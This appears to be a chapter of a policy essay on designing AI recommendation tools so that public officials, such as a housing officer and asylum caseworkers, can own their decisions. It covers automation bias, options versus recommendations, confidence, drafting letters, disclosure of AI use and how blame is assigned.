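The size of these effects may also be out of date, because participants in the budget, wind-turbine, permit and policing experiments all answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, even though the wind-turbine paper appeared in 2026. Some of the pattern could well last, since Germans gave similar answers about the budget in 2019 and about turbines in 2022. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* also reports that most people were still sceptical in its 2025 Trust Survey,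 which asked, among other things, whether they expected agencies to keep humans in charge of critical decisions.

It is hardest to predict how people will react when they are refused. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants didn't learn any outcomes, and the British participants who chose between visa systems were not applying for visas. Only participants in the Chinese study considered a decision that had gone against them and that they were sure was wrong, and in that study involving officials made matters worse. This may be specific to China. But the mother who wrote about the damp is also sure that the decision is wrong, and she may be angrier to read that an officer considered her case than to read that a machine refused it.

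## Writing an AI recommendation that an official can own

The housing officer can't weigh the mother's letter about the damp unless she knows it exists, and that depends mostly on the people who designed the AI adviser. They choose what appears on her screen, in what order, and how much work it takes to agree or disagree.

The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even when available information would show that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can make the bias worse, and that having to answer to other people reduces it. The officer has six minutes per file, so she works under the kind of time pressure that can make it worse.

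People don't always defer to machines, though. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence they had been given. They followed the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance from a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between an algorithm's advice and an expert's.

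An officer who used advice selectively in this way would approve refusals for families she already doubted and look harder at the others. Her overall rate of disagreement with the AI might still seem healthy. Making the AI easier to overrule would not help the families she doubts, so the design also has to require her to answer the same questions about every family.

### Facts, options or a recommendation

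Human advisers have long faced this choice. A civil servant's options memo gives the arguments for and against each course of action, and often adds a recommendation that the minister can accept or cross out. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, calls an adviser who argues for one course an "issue advocate" and one who lays out the range of choices an "honest broker." In his example from *The Honest Broker* (2007), an advocate steers a hungry visitor to a particular restaurant, while an honest broker gives her a guide to the city's restaurants and lets her choose.

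The computer scientist Tim Miller made a similar proposal for software in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). His "evaluative AI" doesn't have to recommend anything. It can rule out unlikely options, and the person then picks an option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it.

Tests of the idea have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who worked this way decided more accurately, and followed bad advice less often, than people who got a recommendation with an explanation, though they also ignored good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and participants made little use of the evidence, which appeared only if they asked for it. An officer with six minutes is unlikely to ask for evidence or follow links to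 it. In a question-answering experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants opened at least one of the listed sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The mother's words should therefore be on the screen, not behind a link.

An adviser that supplies only facts seems the safest choice, and the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has taken that approach with asylum claims. One of its tools uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The ministry designed it so that caseworkers could not decide a claim with the tool alone. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that, in pilots, caseworkers who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. Sampled decisions were about equally good in both groups.

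But specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers saw it, and had removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool suspended, found that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Of 203 summaries that the Home Office checked, 45 (22%) failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), though the checkers may not have applied the same standard as in the pilot.

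Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, gave the official defence in a parliamentary answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), saying that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that the summary is only an aid. If they do read it all, a bad summary does limited harm. But a caseworker with a backlog to clear has a reason to skim the transcript, and according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, there is "a significant risk" that those who rely on summaries will overlook relevant considerations. A summary contains no recommendation, but it can still settle a case by leaving something out, as the brief in Peko-Wallsend did.

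The pilot summaries also did not cite the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said the missing references were why they saved little time. A page number beside each fact would have made the summaries faster to use and easier to check.

The form of an AI's advice should depend on the case. If an applicant lives in another city and the rules exclude non-residents, listing options would waste the officer's time, and a recommendation that cites the address and the rule is enough. Where the rules allow more than one answer, the AI should set out the options and explain what each depends on.

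The city can't leave this choice to whoever trained the model. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* commits the company to models that "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command, with the company's rules first and then the instructions of developers and users, partly because OpenAI values human autonomy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes giving a model clear rules from cultivating good judgement that it can apply in context.

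These are sensible principles for a chatbot, but the "user" they protect is at best the housing officer, and the city writes the instructions she works under. For example, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) instructed models to return only "approve" or "deny" and a one-sentence reason. A model that follows instructions will do the same for a city, however much its developer values people's own judgement.

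### Before or after the official has formed a view

Designers can make people think before they see or accept a machine's answer. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation have older versions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, some used designs that slowed them down, for example by making them wait for the suggestion, and some had no AI.

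| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped a lot when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Across all the questions, the forcing designs were no better than plain explanations, so people who used them must have lost about as much when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. A rough calculation from the averages puts their success when the AI was right at 67%, against 72% with plain explanations. A city that makes its officers think first should expect them to catch more of the AI's errors but also to reject more of its right answers.

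Participants also tended to like the system less if they had done well on the questions where it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier work, where users often found the designs that best reduce over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. An office that asks its staff which version they prefer may therefore choose one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

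Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they were least effective for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

When people work with a language model, how much time they have seems to matter at least as much as when they use it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who could use a model early in a task, late, throughout or not at all. When time was ample, people who had the model throughout remembered less than those who never had it (2.03 against 2.99 on a recall score). Those who got it late did not differ significantly in recall from those who never had it, and they were less one-sided in favour of their own position. When time was short, people who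 got the model late produced fewer arguments than those who had it from the start (2.58 against 3.72).

Both findings apply to the housing officer. If the mother phones, the officer has to remember enough of the file to explain the refusal, so seeing the recommendation first is a disadvantage. But an officer told to form a full view unaided in six minutes will probably form a thin one. Quebec's chief judges can suggest that a judge work out an analysis before consulting the tool because a judge may have days to do so.

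A quicker compromise is to ask her one question, the one most likely to decide the case, before she sees any recommendation. For this family, it would be whether the damp room still counts as a bedroom. The officer could also write down her reasoning so far and have the AI build on it, an approach that *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) set out to compare with ordinary recommendations. That would be too much typing for sixty files a day, but it could suit a minister with one decision to make.

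### Reasons she could give as her own

Explaining a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it, even when it is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

A good reason includes the rule, the fact that meets it and the page where the fact appears, so that the officer can check it quickly. The officer can check "The tenancy record lists three bedrooms (page 2)" in ten seconds, but would have to reread the whole file to check "The applicant's housing need is moderate."

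The same form also suits the law. A court reviewing the refusal will want to know how the council's rules apply to this family, and neither a score nor "Applications like this one usually fail" explains that. The officer should be able to read the reason to the mother over the phone without mentioning the system.

Even a reason in this form may not be the one that produced the recommendation, as in the example of the family marked down for applying in December. The officer can confirm that the stated reason justifies the refusal, but she can't find a hidden reason by reading the recommendation.

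*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The system changes details of the case, asks the model again, and records which changes reverse the recommendation. The resulting certificate shows how the model behaves but isn't meant to describe its reasoning. For the housing file, the city could change the month, the surname and the state of the third bedroom. A reversal caused by the month would mean something is badly wrong, while one caused by the bedroom would show the officer what to check. The certificate's designers add that it isn't enough to decide whether to act on the recommendation, since the same certificate might be good enough for an easily reversed decision but not for a more serious one.

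### Findings of fact and value judgements

A recommendation to refuse a housing application combines facts, such as the number of bedrooms, with value judgements, such as how much damp is tolerable. An officer who signs it may accept those judgements without noticing.

Language models are increasingly reliable at applying a clear rule. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave eight models a legal problem from an older experiment with judges, in which the law fixed the right answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, followed the law in every case. GPT-4o did so in 90% of cases, and the weakest models in half. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but it did not affect any of the models.

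A council would want this from a system that counts bedrooms. It is less reassuring in cases the rule doesn't address, because an adviser that applies "three bedrooms" without error will still refuse the family. The experiment couldn't show whether a model would notice such a gap, since the researchers had chosen a problem that the law settled.

The adviser should therefore say which parts of its answer are facts, which follow from the council's rules, and which need a judgement that nobody has made yet. It should also say who can make that judgement. If the council left it to officers, the housing officer decides for this family. But if damp turns up in a hundred files a year, the council should decide how to handle it, because otherwise each officer will set a different policy.

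When the system has to make an assumption to continue, the officer should be able to change it. *AI Watchdog* mentions a data analysis experiment in which users were better at checking and steering an AI's work when it was broken into steps and assumptions they could edit. A useful switch for the housing officer would set whether the damp room counts as a bedroom and update the result as she flips it. The supplier would have to do some design work to add it, but she could use it in a few seconds.

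### Confidence, and what the adviser has not seen

Many systems display a label such as "high confidence". The officer can't do much with that, because it doesn't tell her what to check.

A better measure of confidence is how often the model gives the same answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an experiment on users' trust, researchers had a language model generate ten answers to each question, each with its reasoning. They showed the most common answer and used its share of the ten as the confidence, which they had found more reliable than asking the model how sure it was. The study of past cases mentioned earlier uses a similar method to find close calls, meaning requests that a model approves in 25% to 75% of runs.

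The officer should see how many runs gave each result. If the system refused the family in seven runs out of ten, a recommendation to refuse reflects the majority but leaves out that a different run could have gone the other way. An office that runs each file only once cannot detect this.

A system can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. If it can't take damp into account, it will recommend refusing the family ten times out of ten, and its recommendation will look certain. So the officer also needs a list of what the system didn't have, such as an inspection report, photographs, or any record newer than the tenancy agreement.

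Telling the model about such gaps can help too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models check whether documents were up to date, using the texts and a separate record. When the record had a gap, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the problems they had missed. Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed, though the test was too small for that result to be statistically significant.

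False alarms also rose again, to about the level seen with the texts alone. The models seem to have stopped relying on the record altogether instead of weighing each item in it. A city that warns its adviser that tenancy records may be out of date should expect it to find more damp rooms, but also to query more rooms that are fine.

The wording of a probability also matters. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) examines how models' advice varies when the same odds are presented as a gain or as a loss. An officer could be influenced in the same way, refusing priority when told "there is a 70% chance that a repair will hold" but granting it when told "there is a 30% chance that the damp will come back." The adviser should include both statements.

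### The best case against

An official who sees only the reasons for a recommendation has to think of the objections herself. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* describes some earlier work that found people relied less on wrong advice if they had to explicitly consider why it might be wrong. The adviser could do some of this for her by presenting the strongest argument for the other answer.

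A language model may leave that argument out of its verdict even after identifying it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested models on claims with conflicting evidence and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicted. The models listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict, but they often picked one side anyway. In two thirds of those one-sided verdicts from GPT-5.6 Terra (18 of 27) and 70% of those from Claude Sonnet 5 (23 of 33), the model's own list included evidence against its verdict.

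If the officer sees only the verdict, she will think the case is simpler than the model's notes suggest. The designers have to show her the notes too, because they can't count on the verdict to reflect them.

Some designs use a second model as a devil's advocate. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites an experiment in which groups found such a model useful for deciding how far to trust another AI's recommendations. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports group discussions in which junior members said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing and raised options the group had overlooked. It also interrupted at bad moments, and the researchers suggest that too much objection would overload a group and worsen its decisions.

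If the adviser invents an objection for every file, the officer will soon stop reading them. It should raise an objection only when the file supports one. For the applicant from another city, it should report only that it found no case against its recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* describes a more ambitious version, in which the assistant shows an argument for the other answer when the user seems to trust it too much. This would require measuring the officer's trust, and staff might reasonably object to that.

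### Whether to supply the finished letter

The finished letter saves more typing than any other part of the system, but it also makes a refusal look settled before anyone has decided.

People seem to change AI drafts less than human ones. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) tested this with scientific abstracts. When authors didn't know who had written an abstract, their edits to the AI's versions were about 63 characters smaller on average. This could be because the AI's drafts needed less work.

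The length of the AI's suggestions matters too. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which sentence-length suggestions did not improve people's writing. Paragraph-length suggestions made it better and faster, but the writers felt less ownership of the text and were less satisfied. Feeling that a text is yours is different from owning a decision, but an officer who doesn't feel that the words are hers has one less reason to check them.

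The city can't rely on discomfort to make officers ask for less help with drafts, either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-generated text to sound more like themselves. Many wanted to work that way again, and a weaker sense of ownership did not seem to put them off.

None of these writers was signing a refusal, and someone writing an abstract knows the subject better than an officer knows a family. An officer with an unfamiliar file is probably even less likely to change the draft. The simplest precaution is to produce the letter after she has decided. She chooses the outcome and types the main reason in a sentence, and the system builds the letter around it. The system can fill in the address, the rule and the appeal rights automatically, because nobody needs to deliberate about them.

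If each sentence takes a minute to write, sixty take an hour, which is a sixth of her day. To save time, the city could require the sentence only for files in which the adviser has found something to weigh, and let the system fill in the reason for the rest.

### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

Critics report that a UK Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), asked staff for an explanation only when they rejected its advice. The report is accurate, with the qualification that IPIC recommends which people's cases immigration staff should act on next and what the action might be, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, described how the tool works in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), drawing on training manuals that the Home Office had released after freedom of information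 requests.

Caseworkers have to accept or reject each recommendation, though some versions let them put it on hold. They must type an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. After rejecting one, they also have to make sure the system doesn't pick up the case again for the same purpose. Managers can run reports on everything staff do in the tool.

The Home Office replied that IPIC provides only recommendations and that the department encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because staff still have to enter the action in another system. Accepting therefore also takes some work, but the work is clerical and the caseworker doesn't have to justify anything.

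In November 2024 the ICO, ruling on a freedom of information dispute, found that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and did not recommend whether to grant or refuse anyone's application. It treated data protection law as a separate question. According to Privacy International, the ICO did not comment on what the human review consisted of. A report published in October 2026 still listed IPIC among the AI tools that the immigration system is trialling or using (Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*).

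Like the investigations planned in Nevada, requiring caseworkers to explain only their rejections can help designers find faults, and notes recording agreement would teach them little. But a caseworker who is behind will notice that accepting a recommendation takes a click, while rejecting it means writing a paragraph. Designers can instead learn about faults by asking a sample of staff afterwards, or by having someone other than the caseworker write up the disagreement.

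The housing officer should have to answer the same question whether she grants or refuses the application, such as "What was the main reason for your decision?" The buttons should be the same size, and neither should be selected in advance. Requiring an explanation every time she accepts the AI's recommendation will produce some boilerplate, but disagreeing will no longer take more work than agreeing. An officer who has to type a reason for refusing this family might also notice that she doesn't have one.

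### The housing file, twice

As things stand, the AI adviser gives the officer this:

> **Recommendation: refuse. Confidence: high.**
>
> Dear applicant,
>
> After careful consideration, the council has decided not to award your household priority for rehousing. Your present home has enough bedrooms for your needs.
>
> You may ask the council to review this decision.

Below it, an "Approve" button sends the letter and a "Reject" button opens a box for an explanation. Everything in the letter might be correct, but the officer would learn nothing from it about the damp. Nobody has carefully considered anything yet, so she would also be signing a false statement.

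Advice she could own might look like this instead. The left column shows what appears on her screen, and the right column notes how it differs.

| The officer's screen | What has changed |
|---|---|
| The applicant writes on page 9: "The back bedroom is black with mould. All five of us have slept in the other two rooms since October." | Her words appear in full, before any answer |
| Does this room count as a bedroom? The council's rules don't cover damp, so this is for you to decide. | The value judgement is separate, and has an owner |
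| The household has five members (page 1). The tenancy record lists three bedrooms (page 2). The rules require three (rule 4). | Each fact has a page and each rule a number |
| Not in the file: an inspection, photographs, or a reply from the landlord. | The gaps are visible |
| If the room counts, refuse. If it doesn't, the family has two bedrooms and qualifies. If you can't tell, order an inspection. | Options replace the single recommendation |
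| In ten runs, the system refused seven times. The other three treated the room as unusable. | A count replaces "high confidence" and shows what the answer depends on |
| Against refusing: nothing in the file contradicts the letter. Against granting: nothing confirms it. | Each side's best point is there |
| Refuse, grant or inspect. Main reason for your decision: | Every choice needs the same explanation, and the letter comes afterwards |

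The left column has fewer than 200 words, which the officer can read in under a minute. If the mother's letter fills a page, about 500 words, reading all of it takes two more minutes. That leaves the officer three minutes for the only question she has to answer herself, and ordering an inspection takes far less than that.

The officer may still refuse. If the inspector finds that a builder could fix the damp in a week, the officer may decide that the room counts because it will soon be usable. But she could then give the mother that reason, and the mother could argue with her about whether the repair will work.

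The advice still has a weak point, because the officer is trusting the system to have found page 9. If it had missed the letter, the screen would have shown three bedrooms, no objection and ten runs out of ten, and the case would have looked like the easy file of the man from another city. Page numbers let her check what the system found but not what it missed. A list of every document in the file, with those the system couldn't read marked, would reduce this problem with little effort.

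### What this costs

Most files needn't take long to handle this way, which matters because the city bought the system to save time. Suppose 6 of the day's 60 files contain a letter about the state of the flat, the same proportion as in the earlier example. If the officer spends four minutes on each of the other 54, she uses 216 of her 360 minutes, which leaves 24 minutes for each of the six. That is just long enough to read all twelve pages of a file like this family's, but not to think about them. With advice like that in the table, she could read the important pages and use the rest of the time to think. The city has to pay extra for inspections, whatever the software looks like.

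The city could also keep the same six minutes per file and raise the quota whenever the advice gets quicker to read. If it does, no screen design will let officials own their decisions.

The harder objection concerns accuracy, because a plain recommendation can do a great deal of good. Switzerland has unusually strong evidence of this from a trial that ran from January 2020 to June 2023. Placement officers entered refugees' cases into a tool that suggested where each refugee should live. Half of the cases, chosen at random, received an algorithm's recommendation and half received one produced in the usual way, and nobody revealed which was which. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that refugees were more likely to find work when the algorithm made the recommendation. If the designers had given the officers a list of options and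 objections, they might have lost some of that gain.

The trial didn't compare different forms of advice, so nobody knows how much the form matters. It also measured success by employment, a standard by which the algorithm's answer could be better or worse. Somebody had already chosen that goal over others, such as living near relatives.

So the city should be most willing to give a plain recommendation where it can measure the error rate and the rules leave no room for judgement. Making the officer think first on those files would probably lower accuracy, as the earlier example of 1,000 cases suggested and the meals experiment supports. Where a file depends on a judgement that the council has left to her, accuracy is not a reason against making her think first, and a finished answer saves time only by making the judgement for her.

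That leaves questions such as whether the damp will come back after a repair, which the AI adviser may well predict better than the officer. The city could have the system print the odds that it will and that it won't, and leave the officer to decide how much risk a family can reasonably be asked to live with. She would then own the decision without having to predict damp as well as the system does.

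## Adopting, announcing and answering for the decision

Suppose the housing officer ordered the inspection. The inspector confirms the mould and reports that the landlord has agreed to a repair, which will take a builder a week. The AI adviser estimates a 70% chance that the repair will last. The officer now has good advice, but she still has to make her own decision, tell the family, and answer for the decision if it goes wrong.

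### From advice to decision

She should check the facts first. The household has five members and the flat has three bedrooms, one of which is unusable today but will probably be usable in a fortnight. If the system has any of this wrong, she corrects it and runs the file again.

Next, she tries to write down the reason for the outcome without mentioning the system. She can write that the home will soon have three usable bedrooms and the rules require three, but not that the system refused seven times out of ten, which would give the mother nothing to argue with. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required something similar in 2016 in the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had referred to a commercial risk score before sending him to prison for six years. The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores, but it required them to explain the other factors that independently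 support the sentence.

Most people can find a reason for almost anything once they have the answer in front of them, so the officer should also try the test on the opposite outcome. "The family has had two usable bedrooms since October, and nobody can promise that the repair will last" is a good reason for granting priority. Since both reasons work, the facts and the rules don't settle the case, and she has to choose. She can't think of a sensible reason for granting priority to the applicant from another city, so she can adopt that recommendation in seconds.

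The officer doesn't have to pick from the options on her screen, which are to refuse, grant or inspect. She could refuse for now and promise to reopen the file if the damp returns. If an officer's software doesn't allow that answer, she has less discretion than her job description suggests.

Then she records why:

> I have refused this request for now. The back bedroom is unusable today, but the inspector expects a one-week repair and the landlord has agreed to it. I considered granting the request because the family has slept in two rooms since October, but decided that two more weeks don't justify moving them ahead of families with no repair coming. I relied on the system's 70% forecast. The case should be reopened if the damp returns.

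The note takes a couple of minutes to type. If the mother phones next month, the officer won't remember the file but can read the note out and discuss it.

### "The system is right more often than I am"

Suppose the officer has seen many landlords' repairs and suspects the damp will be back by winter. The system's forecast is more optimistic, and over the past year its forecasts have been better than the officers'. May she accept its forecast for that reason alone?

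The officer may rely on the forecast. Officials routinely rely on sources more accurate than their own judgment, and she already accepts the inspector's moisture readings without taking her own. "I relied on the forecast because it has been more accurate than our officers' guesses on 400 repairs" is a reason she can give as her own, and the mother can dispute it. The officer is still responsible for the decision even if she privately expected the repair to fail, just as a doctor who trusts a blood test over a hunch is still responsible for the diagnosis.

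But a good overall record on repairs doesn't make the system's estimate reliable when it lacks a relevant fact. Suppose the system gives each of 100 flats a 70% chance of a lasting repair, and 70 of the repairs do last. In ten of the flats, the landlord has already patched the same wall and failed, which the system has no record of, and only two of those ten new repairs last. Of the other 90 repairs, 68 last, or about 76%. If the mother mentions on the phone that the landlord has tried this before, the officer should put the chance nearer 20% than 70%. The officer would be wrong to defer to the system here, even though it is right more often than she is overall.

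So officers have good reason to depart from the forecast when they learn a new fact, but usually not when they just feel differently about the same facts. Those who act on such feelings will replace many correct answers with wrong ones.

It is a different kind of question how much risk of more damp the family should have to accept so that somebody else can have a flat. Being "right more often" means little there, because nobody can check whether an answer is right.

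A serious objection is that some people judge such matters better than others, even though nobody can prove which judgment is correct, and that a system might weigh the family's interests more patiently than a tired officer. On this view, since the family will live with the result, the officer should choose whatever is least likely to wrong them and care less about making up her own mind.

The objection gives her a good reason to consider the system's output, but not to accept a conclusion she can't explain. If the system identifies a consideration she had missed and it convinces her, the reason becomes hers and she can explain it to the mother. The law gave the discretion to her, and habitually deferring to the system would put her in the position of the Minister of Housing in the gravel case. If the council thinks the system weighs damp better than its officers do, it can vote to adopt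 the system's approach openly.

Consistency is a harder case. Suppose the system reports that officers refused 31 of 40 similar applications last year. That is normally a good reason to refuse, because families in the same position should get the same answer. But if officers signed most of those 31 refusals without reading the files, the figure mainly reflects the system's earlier recommendations, and she would be deferring to the system while believing she was following her colleagues.

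### What a tax judge disclosed

The city also has to decide what to tell the family about the AI's part. The First-tier Tribunal's ruling in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) is an unusually clear British example of disclosure. The taxpayers in eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake, wanted documents from HMRC, the UK tax authority. Judge Christopher McNall ordered HMRC to search again for tax returns and correspondence, but refused the taxpayers access to its internal documents and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities. At the end of the ruling he wrote, "I have used AI in the production of this decision."

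Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the ruling as apparently the first published UK judicial decision of its kind. The headline goes further than the judge's own account. He wrote that he had "principally" used AI to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft, and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. He used the judiciary's private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, so the parties' papers did not become public.

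McNall also explained that the case suited this approach because he decided it on written submissions, without a hearing, and nobody's honesty was in question. He quoted an earlier ruling that readers must be able to see that a judge has "brought their own independent judgment to bear", and said he had weighed the arguments entirely himself. Like the Chubut Tribunal, he thought judges generally have no duty to describe their preparatory work, but he considered it appropriate here.

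His statement covers the task, the tool, the check and the person responsible in eight short paragraphs. Readers still have to take his word that the summaries were accurate, since he neither published them nor described how he checked them, and "principally" allows for the possibility that he used the tool in other ways. But a specific statement is more useful than a general assurance because somebody could prove it false, which gives a judge who says he checked the summaries a strong reason to check them.

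HMRC took the opposite approach with its own letters. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, who specialises in claims for research and development tax relief, asked HMRC about its use of language models (SCL, *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, 2025). The rejection letters were so uniform that he suspected AI had helped to reject claims. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters. The First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to answer because the public interest in transparency outweighed that risk (Craggs, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, 2025).

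Uniform letters are poor evidence that an office used AI, since tax offices used templates long before chatbots. But if an office won't answer questions about how it made a decision, people have to guess, and claimants who have just lost money are unlikely to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### The housing letter

With the advice, the inspection and her own note, the officer could send this:

> We have decided not to give your household priority for rehousing at the moment. You told us that the back bedroom is black with mould and that all five of you sleep in the other two rooms. Our inspector visited and agrees. Your landlord has promised to repair the wall by 20 March, and your home will then have the three bedrooms that rule 4 requires. I considered giving you priority anyway, but other families have the same problem and no repair coming. We think there is a 30% chance that the damp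 will come back after the repair. If it does, or if the landlord misses the date, you can call me and I will reopen your application. A computer system summarised your file, set out the options and estimated the chance of the damp returning. I read your letter and the inspector's report, and I made the decision. You can ask me for a copy of what the system produced. If you disagree with the decision, you can ask a different officer to review it by 8 April.

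Her name and direct telephone number go at the bottom.

The paragraph about the AI comes after the reasons because the reasons don't depend on the AI. If the system had recommended an outcome, the letter should include the recommendation and whether she followed it. She should also type the sentence "I read your letter" herself, because if the software inserts it into every refusal, it will soon mean as little to recipients as "after careful consideration".

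If nobody examined the file, an honest letter would say, "A computer system applied the council's rules to your application. No member of staff has looked at it. You can ask for a person to decide it again." If officials would be embarrassed to send that letter, that suggests a problem with the procedure. Honest wording doesn't make the decision lawful if the law doesn't allow the city to automate it.

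### Whether disclosure costs trust

In thirteen experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that participants put less trust in supervisors, professors, analysts and others who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't, apparently because AI use made their work seem less legitimate. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. These results are evidence against the view that openness about algorithms earns trust, which Li and Sun (2025), in *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, describe as widely accepted but not fully validated by research.

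None of those people was an official refusing someone a flat, and the loss may be smaller for officials who explain their own part in the decision. The judge in Fine and colleagues' study lost very little by using an AI tool alongside expertise.

So if the city cares only about trust, staying silent is a gamble that nobody will find out. An office that sends thousands of similar letters will probably have a case like Elsbury sooner or later. The family also has a reason, separate from trust, to want disclosure. If the mother knows that a system summarised her file, she can ask whether the summary included page 9. Being able to ask is worth having even if the sentence about the computer makes her more suspicious, and her suspicion may be justified.

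The opposite risk is that a disclosure reassures people too much. If the officer signed a letter in ten seconds, the statement "A member of staff made the final decision" would be true in a narrow sense, and the courtroom experiments suggest that many readers would find it comforting. A letter that lists what the officer read is harder to misuse.

### The moral crumple zone

Putting the officer's name on the letter gives the family someone to call, but it also lets the city blame the officer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in highly automated systems and the news coverage that followed them. Elish compares the nearest human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system, although the operator may have had little control over it. In one of her examples, the 1979 accident at the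 Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, but much of the blame fell on the operators.

The same thing could happen to the housing officer. If a child in the damp flat ends up in hospital, the city can truthfully tell a reporter that the AI only advises and that an officer approved the refusal. That answer would be unfair to her if she had six minutes, a quota someone else had set, and a summary that left out the mother's letter.

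A fairer rule is that people answer for what they controlled:

| What went wrong | Who should answer | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The letter was on her screen and she ignored it | The officer | The family, through a review, and her manager |
| The system left the letter out | Whoever bought and tested the system, and the supplier under its contract | The council and the regulator |
| She had no time to read the file | The manager who set the quota | The council |
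| The rules didn't cover damp | The councillors | The voters |

She should still take the mother's call, because the family shouldn't have to work out which of these people to ring. She may explain that the system missed the letter, as long as she then reads it and decides again. Explaining the mistake in this way is different from using the system as an excuse. *The Algorithm Made Me Do It and Other Bad Excuses* (2017) argues that algorithms do only what people designed them to do, so humans are to blame for their errors. Language models are much less predictable than that suggests, but somebody still chose to use one and decided how much to test it.

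### Whom people blame

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the fear that judges will follow algorithms to avoid blame. They told participants about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had followed an algorithm, overruled one, decided alone, or decided with a probation officer's advice.

In the first experiment, with 2,765 Americans, participants put about 9% more blame on a judge who followed the algorithm, and about 6% more on one who overruled it, than on one who decided alone. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge. These effects were small, and a second experiment with about 1,400 people found no significant differences.

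The second experiment also suggests why following the algorithm didn't help. People who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and those who thought so assigned more blame. As one participant put it, judges "hold the office". The researchers warn that this part of the analysis is fragile. When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted experts least.

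Other experiments have found that AI deflects blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) gave 1,098 Chinese citizens stories about official errors. Participants assigned less blame when an AI had made the decision or helped with it, and more when they learned how deserving the victim was. In American research covering courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, AI advice made a biased decision-maker seem less responsible, but a human adviser's input had about the same effect.

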